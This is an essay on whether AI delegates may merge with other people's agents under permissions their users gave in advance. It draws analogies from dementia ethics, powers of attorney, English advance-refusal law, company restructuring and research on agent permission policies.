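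The difficulty is telling values from passing wants. Philosophers use the example of a man with dementia who badly wants a new truck and doesn't see that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's security, which he also cares about. His trustee should try to persuade him, but may refuse if that fails. So when the woman says that her brother must have no part in her affairs, her delegate would have to find out whether she holds to this steadily and for a reason (perhaps he once cheated their sister) or whether it changes with her mood. Counting how often she says it isn't enough, because people with dementia often repeat themselves. Jaworska's argument also no longer applies if the disease destroys the ability to value anything, and the earlier permission might then regain its authority.

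*Advance decisions in dementia* claims more modestly that people with dementia have some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them. This is a good reason not to force a treatment on someone who is resisting it. It gives less protection to a person whose delegate merges silently, because she would keep her sense of liberty if she never noticed the merger.

### Is she still the same person?

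A more radical objection is that the earlier person had no right to decide, because the later one is somebody else. Dworkin explained in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that many theories of personal identity require psychological continuity. If a woman with severe dementia has no important connections of memory and personality with her former self, those theories imply that the former self no longer exists and that we should treat the patient as a new person. A directive from the first woman would then have no more authority over the second than a stranger's would. Dworkin himself thought that identity survives dementia.

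If the later woman is a new person, as the radical version holds, it isn't obvious why she should own the earlier woman's savings. She also wouldn't have appointed the delegate, and if the earlier woman has in effect died, its authority ended with her. The delegate then couldn't go ahead with the merger, but it also couldn't pay for the later woman's care. Hardly anybody wants that, so it is better to treat the changes as a matter of degree.

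*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* replies to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who would carry out a directive like Margo's out of respect for her earlier life, which was full and complete and had its own unity. The paper argues that if the later stage is only weakly connected with that life, a directive made in the earlier stage has correspondingly weaker authority. Two years probably make little difference for Alice, but a permission she signed at 25 and forgot would have much less authority over her at 60.

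But this kind of change doesn't always favour the later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. Years later he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that the wife might think she made her promise to the young man, that her middle-aged husband can't speak for him, and that nobody can now release her. If Alice's delegate reasoned this way, Alice's refusal would count for less the more she changed. A defender of present wishes can avoid this result only by saying that the delegate serves whoever is the principal now, which is the point in dispute.

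### Mill and the contract of slavery

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument against letting people bind themselves completely. In *On Liberty* (1859) he holds that society should generally leave people alone in what concerns only themselves, but that the law shouldn't enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. The principle of freedom, he writes, can't require that the man should be "free not to be free". We respect his voluntary choices out of regard for his liberty. By selling himself he gives up all later use of that liberty, so enforcing the sale would defeat the reason for respecting his choice.

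A merger falls well short of slavery. Alice can still go where she likes, change jobs and sign her own letters. She has lost an agent, and people change agents all the time. If she can appoint a new delegate the next morning, Mill's argument hardly applies. It applies more if the joint agent holds her savings, if landlords and employers will deal only with agents, and if she cannot leave the merger. Even then, it would be a stretch to call this slavery, because nobody owns her and the joint agent still gives some weight to her interests.

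A narrower argument of Mill's, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), fits better. He trusts people to judge their own interests, except when they try to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. That trust depends on experience, which they lack when they sign, and once they have it the contract prevents them from acting on it. Alice has never lived with a joint agent, so this is a good objection to a permanent merger on untested terms but a weak one to a six-month trial. It applies just as much if she agrees to a permanent merger tonight, fully informed, so it supports a right to leave after the merger more than a right to change her mind before it.

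### Ask her, or estimate what she would say

People who favour present wishes can also propose a procedure. When an offer arrives, the delegate should stop before it reveals anything important or hands anything over. It should tell Alice who the partner is, what weight she would get and how she could leave, show her what she signed, and wait for an answer. She can now learn nearly everything she couldn't have known two years ago. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president in the 2000s, took a similar view of medical care. It welcomed planning ahead and naming a proxy, but held that no legal instrument can replace wise and loving choices made "on the spot", when the dilemma is clear.

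Asking the principal does little harm, because a merger can usually wait a day. But whoever words the question has some influence over the answer, so Bob's delegate shouldn't be allowed to word it.

If Alice is under anaesthetic or out of reach, her delegate could estimate what she would now say. In medicine, a version of this is called substituted judgment. The person deciding tries to work out what the patient would want in the circumstances if she had capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox order is to honour a specific directive first, to use substituted judgment if there isn't one, and to fall back on the patient's best interests if nobody knows enough about her. The present-wishes view changes this order by treating the signed permission as evidence of what Alice would now want, along with what she has said and done since.

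If Alice is asleep, a delegate only has to predict what she would say if someone woke her. For the woman with dementia, the delegate could make at least two predictions, one of what she would say if asked this afternoon and another of what she would say if she became competent again for an hour. She might say yes in one case and no in the other. Substituted judgment uses the second prediction. Jaworska's argument suggests something in between, where the delegate starts from the values the woman has now and does the reasoning that she can't.

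In agency law, according to the American Law Institute, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree, even if she has said nothing. But he can't act on a guess that she would agree, because his belief has to rest on something she has conveyed to him. A delegate could follow the same pattern. An estimate that Alice would now refuse would stop the merger, and an estimate that she would accept would count only if she had also signed a permission. This would prevent some good mergers, but a mistaken guess couldn't by itself deprive her of a loyal delegate.

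*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, considers a closely related idea, "roboagents", which are chatbots with authority to make medical decisions for people who have lost capacity. One model is a personal AI companion, and the other is a chatbot without training on the patient's own values and preferences. A companion that has talked with someone every day for ten years may be a better guide to her present tastes than a form from the beginning of that time, and it is available at any hour to someone who has no family.

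The essay lists tensions over autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and physicians' well-being, and calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance on the status of such systems. Personal training makes bias especially troubling, because a language model can then give the most common view in its training data in the patient's own favourite phrases, so that a stranger's opinion sounds like hers. Family trust is a problem because the relatives have nobody to appeal to. *A New Online Tool for Creating an Advance Directive*, from the American bioethics centre CBHD, notes that a patient who names a person to decide for her can explain the choice while she is well. When an AI reconstructs her wishes after she has lost capacity, she can't tell anyone that it has got them wrong.

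Mergers add a conflict of interest, because the delegate would be estimating whether its principal wants it replaced. A roboagent deciding how to treat a patient's pneumonia does not have that conflict. The delegate may also have negotiated the merger's terms, and the company that runs it may earn a fee from the joint agent. A separate system with no part in the merger could make the estimate, but it would need access to the same private history.

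### What can Alice promise?

Bob has a serious objection to this. If Alice can always withdraw, she can't promise him anything, which hurts them both. Suppose the merger is worth 100 to each of them, and Bob has to spend 30 preparing for it. Once he has spent the money, Alice can threaten to leave unless he accepts a weight that cuts his share to 10. Agreeing leaves him 20 worse off than if he had never started, but refusing leaves him 30 worse off. If he foresees this, he won't start, and Alice loses her 100. Schelling defended the freedom to bind oneself for this reason.

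The menagerie example gives part of the answer. The owner could always stop the agent from buying horses, but she might have to pay for breaking their contract. Alice could likewise promise Bob 30 if she withdraws. He would then have no reason to accept less than 30 from the merger, so her threat to withdraw couldn't leave him worse off than if he had never started. Mill would probably not have objected, since he thought people should be free to withdraw from almost any engagement except those about money or money's worth.

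Compensating Bob doesn't solve everything. Alice may not have 30. If Bob's delegate has already revealed how little he would settle for, the loss is hard to price, and no payment will make Alice's delegate forget it. The payment also has to stay modest. If Bob asked for 500, Alice would still be free to refuse tonight, but only in the sense that a tenant is free to leave a flat when her landlord will keep everything she owns.

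## The case for limited advance authority

A withdrawal payment settles what Alice owes Bob if she says no, but not what her delegate may do when she can't answer because she is unconscious, missing or too ill to follow the question. A middle position gives the permission she signed authority of its own, beyond its value as evidence of what she would say, but only for the kind of merger she named, in circumstances she foresaw, and until she withdraws it. Her delegate may merge within those limits without guessing what she would say now, but otherwise it has to ask her or not merge.

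Nobody seems to have worked this position out for AI mergers. But legislators have set similar limits for property and for medical treatment, with quite different rules in each area about what a person can consent to in advance.

### What a power of attorney allows

The fullest American text on powers of attorney over property is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) wrote for the states to adopt. It leaves medical decisions to other laws. It also defines an agent as a person, which includes companies and other legal entities but not software, so Alice would have to give the power to a human being or to the company that runs her delegate. Its rules are still a useful model because they cover most of the questions that a merger permission raises.

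The power is durable, meaning it survives the principal's incapacity, unless she writes otherwise. An earlier uniform act had the opposite default. The drafters changed it because they assumed most people want their agent to carry on so that they don't need a court-appointed guardian. The woman with dementia would therefore keep her delegate, whereas the Californian default would end its authority. If a court later appointed someone to manage her money, the delegate's authority would continue until the court limited it. Under the older act, the appointee could have cancelled it himself.

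A power of attorney takes effect when the principal signs it, unless she makes it a springing power, which starts on a date or event she has chosen. She can name the person who certifies in writing that the event has happened. If the event is her incapacity and she has named nobody, a doctor can certify that she is unable to manage her affairs, or a lawyer, judge or suitable official can certify that she is missing, in prison or stranded abroad. Relatives can't use this fallback to challenge a finding by the person she picked. That person may be the agent, so if Alice lets her delegate certify that the conditions for a merger have been met, the delegate decides when its own permission begins.

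NCCUSL is lukewarm about springing powers because it thinks anyone trustworthy enough to hold one should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate power. In a survey for the project, 61 percent of the lawyers who replied said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23 percent said springing ones, though 89 percent wanted the law to allow springing powers. NCCUSL's reasoning suits bill-paying better than merging. Alice may trust her delegate with her bank account every day and still want the delegate to merge only if she becomes incapable, because a merger would replace the delegate she trusts.

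A power ends on revocation or death, when its purpose is complete, or on any date the principal has set. A spouse's authority also ends when either spouse files for divorce, unless the principal has provided otherwise. A power doesn't end because of its age alone, since in the drafters' view it does not become "stale". A new power doesn't cancel an old one just by being inconsistent with it. If Alice signed a merger permission in 2026, and in 2028 signed a new power of attorney that didn't mention it, the permission would still stand.

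The Act also imposes duties that the principal can't waive. An agent has to act in good faith, stay within the authority she gave him, and follow her reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. These duties apply even to acts she has expressly authorized, so an agent with power to make gifts shouldn't make one he knows she no longer wants. By this standard, Alice's permission would allow her delegate to merge but never require it to.

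"Actually knows" would be a much more demanding requirement for a delegate that has read all of Alice's messages than for a nephew who visits twice a year. If she messaged a friend to complain that Bob had started gambling, her nephew could honestly say he didn't know, but the delegate could not.

A principal can relax an agent's duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. The drafters give the example of someone who wants her agent to invest her money in his own business to help that side of the family. Unless she makes this clear, the investment may look like a breach of duty. A joint agent that also serves Bob can't be loyal to Alice alone, so her permission would have to accept divided loyalty explicitly.

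### Acts that need a grant of their own

Under section 201, even an agent with authority to do everything the principal could do needs express authority to make a gift, create or change a trust, change who takes her property by survivorship or as a named beneficiary, pass on his authority to someone else, or give up her right to a survivor's pension. The Act's standard form lists these powers separately after a warning, and the principal has to initial each one she wants to grant. In the survey, which drew 371 replies, more than 70 percent agreed that the power to make gifts should have to be granted expressly.

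According to NCCUSL, these acts are on the list because they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. If any serious financial risk were enough, however, the list would be much longer. An agent with general authority over land can sell the principal's house, mortgage it, or put it into a company in exchange for a share, and doing any of these badly could ruin her. But a sale leaves the proceeds in her account, where the agent still manages them for her. Most of the listed acts instead give something away for no return, change who gets it when she dies, or hand the agent's discretion to another person.

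A deep merger always does the last of these, because the joint agent takes over the decisions. If passing on authority needs express words, replacing the agent altogether surely should too. A merger may also be partly a gift. In the example of the thirteen cakes, a weight of 0.49 left Alice with none, so anything her delegate had contributed would have gone to Bob. A merger also puts her estate plan at risk, because the joint agent may keep using pooled assets to serve Bob after she dies. By the drafters' own reasoning, a deep merger belongs on the list.

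General authority ought to let Alice's delegate join a bargaining club for her. Alice gives up sole control of her assets for a share in something more productive, much as a landowner does when she puts land into a company, and her delegate can leave the club just as the landowner's agent can sell the shares. A deep merger can be seen as the same kind of exchange, but afterwards nobody is left whose job is to notice if it has turned out badly for Alice.

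Another rule in section 201 is relevant to a delegate's conflict of interest when it helps arrange its own replacement. Unless the power of attorney provides otherwise, an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use a listed power to give himself an interest in the principal's property. By analogy, if the company that runs Alice's delegate stood to earn a fee from the joint agent, her permission should have to mention the fee.

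Requiring express words has a drawback, because people don't initial boxes for things they have never heard of. A woman who signed a general power before anyone offered mergers, and who then developed dementia, would go on paying too much for her care, and her family would probably have to ask a court for help. The Act makes it fairly easy to go to court. Relatives, carers and heirs can ask a judge to interpret the power or review what the agent has done, though the principal can have the case dismissed if she still has the capacity to revoke. Anyone the agent asks to accept the power can also go to court, so Bob could get a ruling on whether Alice's clause covers their merger before he spends his 30 preparing for it.

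### English tests for an advance refusal

A power of attorney lets a principal choose who will decide. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, an adult with capacity can also make a decision herself in advance, by refusing a specified treatment that someone might propose after she has lost the capacity to consent to it. She may limit the refusal to particular circumstances and write it in everyday language, such as "tummy" for "stomach", an example from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*.

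The refusal has to be valid. It stops being valid if she withdraws it while she has capacity, which she can do by any means, including out loud. It also stops being valid if she later signs a lasting power of attorney (the English version of a durable power) that lets someone else decide about the same treatment, or if she has "done anything else clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining her fixed decision.

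The refusal also has to be applicable. It does not apply if she still has capacity when the question comes up, if the treatment isn't the one she specified, or if a circumstance she specified is missing. It also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances she didn't anticipate exist and would have changed her decision. A refusal that passes both tests counts as if she had made it with full capacity when the question came up, and treating her anyway can be unlawful. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026), a discussion paper by an English barrister, describes the case of Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed artificially for 22 months against the terms of her refusal. The hospital trust settled the family's claim for £45,000.

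Under the capacity test, Alice's advance permission to merge would matter only if she couldn't decide when the merger was due. If she were awake and competent then, her earlier decision would have no effect, and she would make the choice herself.

For the woman with dementia, the test of inconsistent conduct matters most. The courts first considered it in a case about a woman who had refused blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness and later turned to Islam, which removed the reason for her refusal. The test is harder to apply if the contrary behaviour begins only after the patient has lost capacity. A narrow reading that excluded such behaviour would give doctors a clear rule, but Ruck Keene points out that they might then have to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. In *Re PW* (2021), Mr Justice Poole held that later words and actions can count, though he warned courts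 not to strain to find an inconsistency. In *Re QQ* (2016), another judge said in passing that contrary views a patient expressed "recently and fleetingly" would not undo a refusal.

So if the woman once agreed to merge with her siblings' delegates and gets upset one bad afternoon when someone mentions her brother, her permission would survive. If she has refused his calls and torn up his letters for months, it probably wouldn't. Her carers wouldn't have to show that she still understood what a merger was.

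English judges have also been unwilling to let patients give up the ability to change a decision through their later behaviour. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), a woman with severe anorexia had written that nobody should treat contrary behaviour as a change of decision. The judge said he would have found that instruction invalid. Ruck Keene thinks a court could strike out such a sentence and leave the rest of the document in force. The Dutch self-binding directive, by contrast, exists to give effect to instructions like hers. An English court that took Ruck Keene's approach to mergers would enforce the limits in Alice's permission but not a clause telling her delegate to ignore her.

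### Why a no binds doctors and a yes doesn't

The Act has no counterpart for requests. A patient can bind her doctors not to ventilate her, but if she writes that she wants ventilation, they only have to take her wish into account when they decide what is best for her. (Even a refusal has limits, since doctors can give some compulsory psychiatric treatment in spite of one.)

The leading case on requests is the Court of Appeal's *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005). Leslie Burke had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually leave him unable to swallow. He feared that doctors would decide his life was no longer worth living and stop feeding him by tube. The first judge ruled that Burke's own decision, whether made at the time or in an advance directive, settled that tube feeding was in his best interests. His doctors would have to provide it until he was comatose and close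 to death, or find a doctor who would. *Court rules in favour of GMC's guidance on withholding treatment* (Dyer, 2005) reports that doctors feared the ruling could force them to give futile or harmful treatments on demand.

The Court of Appeal set the ruling aside. It held that a competent patient can refuse treatment even when it would save his life, but can't insist on a treatment simply because he wants it. Doctors decide which options would do him some good, and he can choose among those or decline them all. The court thought Burke's fear unfounded, because a hospital that admits a patient already has a duty to take reasonable steps to keep him alive. That duty exists whether or not he has expressed a wish to live, though such a wish would reinforce it. A doctor who stopped feeding him against that wish, in order to end his life, would have no defence to a charge of murder.

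*Taking account of the views of the patient* (2007), an article in a family law journal, defends the first judge and argues that some in the medical profession misread his decision. But neither the judge nor his defenders had to say what happens when a patient demands useless treatment, which was what worried the doctors.

### Does the difference hold for mergers?

If the medical rule applied in full to mergers, Alice's advance refusal would bind her delegate, but her advance consent would only express a wish. Whether the rule applies depends on the reasons for it.

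One reason a patient's request doesn't bind a doctor is that it calls on the doctor's own work and judgment, which must meet professional standards. Alice's delegate has no similar ground for refusing, since its purpose is to carry out her requests. But the reason does apply to Bob, whom she can't compel to merge. It might also apply to the company that runs her delegate, which could decline to support a merger it thought unsafe.

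Another difference is that Burke wanted to create a duty, while Alice is only permitting her delegate to go through with a merger. The nearest medical parallel is a proposal by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Ruck Keene reports that it considered letting people consent in advance to care arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty. The consent would not apply if the person's later actions clearly indicated that others shouldn't rely on it. Under this proposal, advance consent would have legal force, but the same kind of conduct that overrides an advance refusal would override it.

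Advance consent is ordinary in property transactions. Someone can sell a house under a power of attorney the owner signed ten years ago, and the sale binds the owner. To the extent that a merger is a property transaction, it would be odd to treat an AI agent's advance permission as a mere wish.

The treatment of doubt does carry over. A mistaken refusal of medical treatment can kill the patient, so the English Act sets stricter requirements when life is at stake. The refusal must be written, signed and witnessed, and the patient must state that it applies even if her life is at risk. While a court is settling a dispute, doctors may give life-sustaining treatment. The law favours keeping her alive because death can't be reversed. With a deep merger, holding off is the reversible option, since Alice can usually look for another partner next year.

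In medicine, respecting a refusal often conflicts with caution, and the law has to balance the two. In a merger, caution usually supports honoring the refusal, so an advance veto is easier to defend than an advance refusal of a ventilator. A veto is also easier to write, because "never with my brother" needs no further terms, while advance consent has to specify partners, weights and ways to exit.

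But a veto can leave Alice worse off. If everyone else on her street has merged and their joint agent deals only with other large agents, a delegate on its own may have little left to bargain over. If she wrote "no mergers" when joint agents were rare, she may not have foreseen this. Her veto should therefore be subject to the same test of unforeseen circumstances that the English Act applies to refusals of treatment.

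A delegate following the middle position would obey a veto unless it could point to a fact of that kind. It would use a permission only if it had no doubt that every condition held and that nothing Alice had since said or done suggested she had changed her mind.

### Objections from both sides

Bob will object that limits like these leave him with nothing. Two years after Alice signs, there will always be some new fact, such as a change in interest rates, a new model from the company behind his delegate, or his remarriage. If any such fact releases Alice from her consent, a "limited" permission differs from a revocable one only in requiring more paperwork.

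Under the English test, a new fact counts only if it would have changed Alice's decision. His remarriage probably wouldn't have, but she might well have cared that his employer now controls his delegate. The delegate still has to estimate what Alice would have thought, but that question is much narrower than what she would want all things considered, and anyone who raises it has to name the new fact.

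Even so, the test can be read so broadly that it defeats the rule. Suppose the new fact is that the woman with dementia now dislikes the arrangement. Someone might argue that she would never have signed had she foreseen this, so the permission doesn't apply. Ruck Keene says this argument, in medical cases, comes "perilously close" to replacing autonomy with paternalism. If it were accepted, no directive could prevail over a later objection, even one the person had expected and planned for. A change in her feelings should therefore count, if at all, as inconsistent conduct, which has to be clear.

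Simple limits can also have unintended effects. In a 2012 case, a man with motor neurone disease, known as XB, could communicate only by moving his eyes. He had refused in advance any further life-sustaining treatment from the point when he could no longer communicate. His form, which came from the internet, had a "valid until" box that a professional had filled in without discussing it with him. The dispute reached a judge on a Friday, and the hearing finished the following Tuesday, one day before the date on the form. The judge found that XB had never meant to set a time limit. Without that finding, his refusal would have lapsed while he was conscious but unable to make another.

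Dresser and others who side with the later person would raise the opposite worry, that a permission can fit the facts exactly and still bind someone to something she never considered. Suppose Alice's permission named Bob, a weight of 0.6 and a three-year term, and the proposed merger matches all three. When she signed, joint agents arranged deliveries and split utility bills. Now they also decide which medical insurer to use and what to disclose to it. Her wording doesn't exclude this. Neither the American Act nor the English one requires people to renew what they have signed, so the law wouldn't prompt her to review it.

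The test of unforeseen circumstances would probably catch this case, if the delegate applied it honestly. But the example suggests that advance authority over mergers will have a shorter useful life than the medical kind. Ventilators affect patients much as they did ten years ago, so a refusal from 2016 still concerns roughly what the patient had in mind. AI agents change so fast that even a two-year-old permission may well be applied to something new that would have mattered to the person who signed it. Alice can reread and re-sign hers every spring, but the woman with dementia can't, and her delegate, unlike Alice's, has nothing else to go on.

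## Can the conditions for an unseen merger be written down?

Investors in private companies often agree to sales that nobody has proposed yet. They sign a drag-along clause, which obliges them to sell their shares with everyone else's if a later sale meets stated conditions. Bayard's *Chancery Court Clarifies Scope of Advanced Waiver of Right to Sue* (2023), a law firm's account of a Delaware case, describes venture funds that signed one when they invested in a company called Fugue. The funds also promised not to sue over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty (roughly, the duty of those who control a company to be loyal to its owners). They sued anyway when a sale took place.

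The court held that a promise like this can be valid. According to the law firm Dechert (2023), the promise must be reasonable and cover specific transactions, and a blanket promise would probably fail. Dechert also says that no such promise excuses an intentional breach. Hinckley Allen, another law firm, says the promise may not bind some shareholders, such as employees who received shares as an incentive.

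Alice is more like the employee than the fund, since she has no lawyers to bargain over the wording. But the case suggests that a person can consent to a deal she hasn't seen if the document describes it closely enough.

### What Alice would have to write

Say Alice is about to start a year of hospital treatment that will sometimes leave her unable to deal with her affairs for weeks. She wants her delegate to be able to merge during those weeks if a good offer comes up, and her friend Carla has agreed to help. Her permission might look like this.

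| Term | What Alice writes | Why she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | I haven't answered my delegate's messages for three days | Otherwise it could merge while she is able to decide |
| Partners | Private individuals, with verified identities | Agreeing to merge with Bob isn't agreeing to merge with his employer |
| Minimum gain | 10 percent over having no merger | A trivial gain isn't worth a loyal delegate |
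| Minimum weight | 0.4 | The forecast gain may be wrong, and the weight affects every later decision |
| Reserved matters | My medical treatment and the sale of my home | She doesn't want to share these decisions at any price |
| Disclosure | Who the partner is, who runs the joint agent, what it costs, how I can leave | Nobody can check an offer without these facts |
| Notice | Tell Carla and me seven days before the commit point | Stopping is still cheap then |
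| Expiry | Twelve months from today | Joint agents may soon do things she hasn't imagined |
| Reconfirmation | Ask me again every three months if I'm well | She may have changed her mind without telling anyone |
| Checker | Carla checks the offer against this list | Her delegate shouldn't mark its own work |
| Doubt | Don't merge | She can usually find another partner later |

Even these short entries leave gaps. "Twelve months" could mean that her delegate has to merge within the year, or that any merger ends when the year does. If it means only the first, a merger in month eleven could last for decades, so she should write a date for each. If the reconfirmation entry leaves out the words "if I'm well", the permission would lapse whenever she was too ill to renew it, which is when she needs it. Adding them means someone has to judge whether she is well.

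The weight of 0.4 has no definite meaning until the permission fixes a scale, because a utility function has no natural unit. If Bob's delegate multiplies all its scores by ten, it still ranks every outcome as before. But in the sum $0.5U_A + 0.5(10U_B)$ Bob's interests now count ten times as much as Alice's, so her effective weight is 1/11, or about 0.09. One remedy is to score each person's position without the merger as 0 and the best result the merger could give that person as 1. This stops a delegate from gaining weight by multiplying its scores, though it could still misreport what its principal prefers.

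### No worse off than what?

Both that scale and Alice's 10 percent depend on what would happen without the merger. English company law makes a similar comparison when a company in financial trouble asks a court to impose a rescue plan on a group of creditors who voted against it. The court must be satisfied, among other things, that the plan would leave none of them worse off than in "the relevant alternative", meaning whatever the court considers most likely to happen without the plan. Snowden, Zacaroli and Floyd (2025), three judges of the Court of Appeal, interpreted this test in *Saipem SpA & Ors v Petrofac Limited & Anor*.

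Petrofac, an energy services group, had proposed a plan that Saipem and Samsung, its partners in a disastrous refinery project, opposed. They first argued that the plan should be compared with a different rescue on terms they had offered, but on appeal they accepted that the alternative was liquidation. In a liquidation Samsung would probably have recovered between 6.9 and 9.3 percent of its main claim, while the plan offered about 10.2 percent. According to the law firm CMS, the two companies still said they would be worse off under the plan because liquidation would have removed a competitor. The court rejected this, holding that the test compares only the value of creditors' rights, not their wider commercial interests.

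Saipem and Samsung won on a different point. Investors who put in new money stood to get over two-thirds of the restructured company, and the court held that the first judge was wrong to find this justified. The law firm Freshfields concludes that a court must consider how a plan shares out the value it creates, as well as whether it passes the no-worse-off test. In August 2025 another judge refused a plan for the energy company Waldorf on similar grounds. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, he thought no dissenting creditor would be worse off but that Waldorf hadn't shown the plan to be fair. A later Waldorf plan succeeded, and Milbank's *Re Waldorf Production UK plc* (2026) reports that the court again read the no-worse-off test narrowly.

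The same disputes could arise over Alice's merger. Her delegate, working alone, now brings her $10,000 a year in lower bills and better returns, and an offer would raise this to $11,000, a gain of 10 percent. But if her neighbours are merging and shops are losing interest in lone delegates, she might get only $8,000 next year without a merger, which would make the same offer 37.5 percent better than staying out. If someone else would give her $12,000, the offer is about 8 percent worse than her best alternative.

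The English baseline, whatever is most likely to happen without a deal, is realistic, but a large joint agent could lower it by refusing to deal with Alice and then make a poor offer that passed the test. She can prevent this by fixing the baseline at $10,000 on the day she signs. But then her delegate would have to turn down $9,500 even if prices had changed through nobody's fault and she could expect only $8,000 otherwise.

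A merger can also pass the test on its forecast and still leave her worse off. If an offer has an even chance of bringing her $14,000 or $8,000, the average is $11,000, which meets her 10 percent requirement, but half the time she would lose by accepting. Requiring that she be no worse off whatever happens, rather than on average, would rule out almost every merger.

### Three offers

Alice fixes the baseline at $10,000. During the year her delegate receives three offers, each when she is too ill to answer. We assume for simplicity that the delegate considers each offer separately.

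| | Bob | Nine households | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Forecast value to Alice | $11,800 (+18%) | $14,000 (+40%) | $11,500 (+15%) |
| Alice's weight | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reserved matters | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Result | Passes | Fails the weight floor | Passes |

Bob's offer is the kind Alice had in mind when she wrote the terms. The second offer comes from a joint agent that already serves nine households and would count all ten equally. It is forecast to bring in by far the most money, and a tenth of the weight is a fair share among ten. But Alice had imagined merging with one other person, so her minimum weight of 0.4 excludes any merger of more than two people on equal terms. She might regret that, or she might be glad, since with a weight of 0.1 she would have little influence if the forecast turned out wrong.

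Dan's offer meets every term, but he owns the building where Alice's mother rents a flat. The joint agent would raise the mother's rent by $100 a month, and Alice's half of the increase, $600 a year, is part of her $1,500 gain. Without it the gain would be 9 percent and the offer would fail. Alice never thought of this, and none of the facts she asked for would have revealed it. Carla knows the mother and notices the problem at once, but her only task under the document is to check the offer against the list, and she has no doubt that it fits.

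### Rules, standards and a trusted judge

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation that may arise, as nearly all contracts don't. In the theory that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began in the 1980s, much depends on who has residual control, the power to decide what the contract doesn't settle. Alice has left this power with her delegate without meaning to, because any offer that meets her terms may go ahead.

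In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply this theory to the related question of whether a digital platform may shut out an AI agent that a user has authorized to operate her account. In their model, users, agent companies and platforms invest before they bargain. If the platform can always refuse, users and agent companies invest too little, because the platform can demand a share once they have spent the money. If users always have the right to send an agent, agent companies spend too little on safety, because others bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu favour a middle arrangement in which the platform must accept agents that meet verifiable standards but may refuse any others. Their simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate effects in any real dispute.

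Alice could divide control in a similar way. Her delegate could act alone on any point she had settled in writing, and Carla would decide the rest. Someone would still have to notice that Dan's offer raised a point Alice hadn't settled.

A standard, such as "merge only if it would be fair to me and my family", would cover the mother's rent without mentioning rent. It might also let her join the nine households. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in the 1990s that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are better suited to situations that come up often. Alice may merge once or twice in her life, which favours a standard. A company that supplied the same form to a million people could afford careful rules, and after the first complaint it could add one about relatives' rent. But somebody has to apply a standard, and if that is the delegate, Bob cannot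 know in advance what it will consider fair.

Carla could apply one, and she already knows things about Alice that no document contains. But she can also be wrong, busy or biased toward Dan. For a deep merger, it seems best to let her refuse an offer that meets the rules but not approve one that breaks them. Alice would then lose the nine households, but nobody could talk Carla into a merger that the document excludes. For a bargaining club that Alice can leave next month, letting Carla both refuse offers that meet the rules and approve ones that break them would do little harm.

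Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when biobanks collect blood and tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet, because donors can't consent to each study when they give samples. With broad consent, a donor agrees once to a wide class of future research, an ethics committee reviews each project, and the donor can usually withdraw. UK Biobank recruited about half a million volunteers in roughly this way. Dynamic consent uses an online system that tells donors about new projects and lets them change their choices over the years. Its supporters think one signature isn't enough to justify decades of research. Defenders of broad consent reply that repeated requests are a burden, and that good committees protect donors better than frequent notices.

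Broad consent works partly because a single study usually requires little more of the donor once she has given the sample. A merger could take control of Alice's savings, and no committee reviews mergers, so broad consent to a merger would lack much of what makes it acceptable in research. Dynamic consent would suit the weeks when Alice is well, but it depends on her paying attention. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points to cookie banners, which have taught people to click without reading. One suggestion there is that an agent should ask only when it departs from its expected path, though exactly when it should ask remains an open question.

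*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence on how people use standing rules. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only the cases that a model referred to them. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information).

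The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for those who decided every case and 54 percent for those who had the model's help. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it two times in three. The study took each person about eleven minutes and involved no real money, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, so the exact gap may not hold up. The preference for "ask" should still concern anyone designing a merger form, because if most people tick "ask me", the form will leave open what should happen during the weeks when they can't answer.

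### What present systems can enforce

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital counterpart to a signed authorization. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol people use when they let an app read their calendar. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It can limit what the agent may do, and it should include conditions such as an expiry date or an address where others can check whether the user has revoked it. A shop or another agent could verify all this before dealing with the user's agent.

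South and colleagues compare three ways of setting the limits. Ordinary software can enforce structured rules reliably, but these rules suit resources, such as a folder or an account, better than open-ended tasks. Plain language is easy to write but too ambiguous to rely on alone. Asking the user for approval catches unusual cases, but only until she tires of the requests and approves everything. They propose combining the three, with a language model turning the user's sentence into structured rules that she then reviews. They report no experiment on this, and they leave for future work how reliably a model translates.

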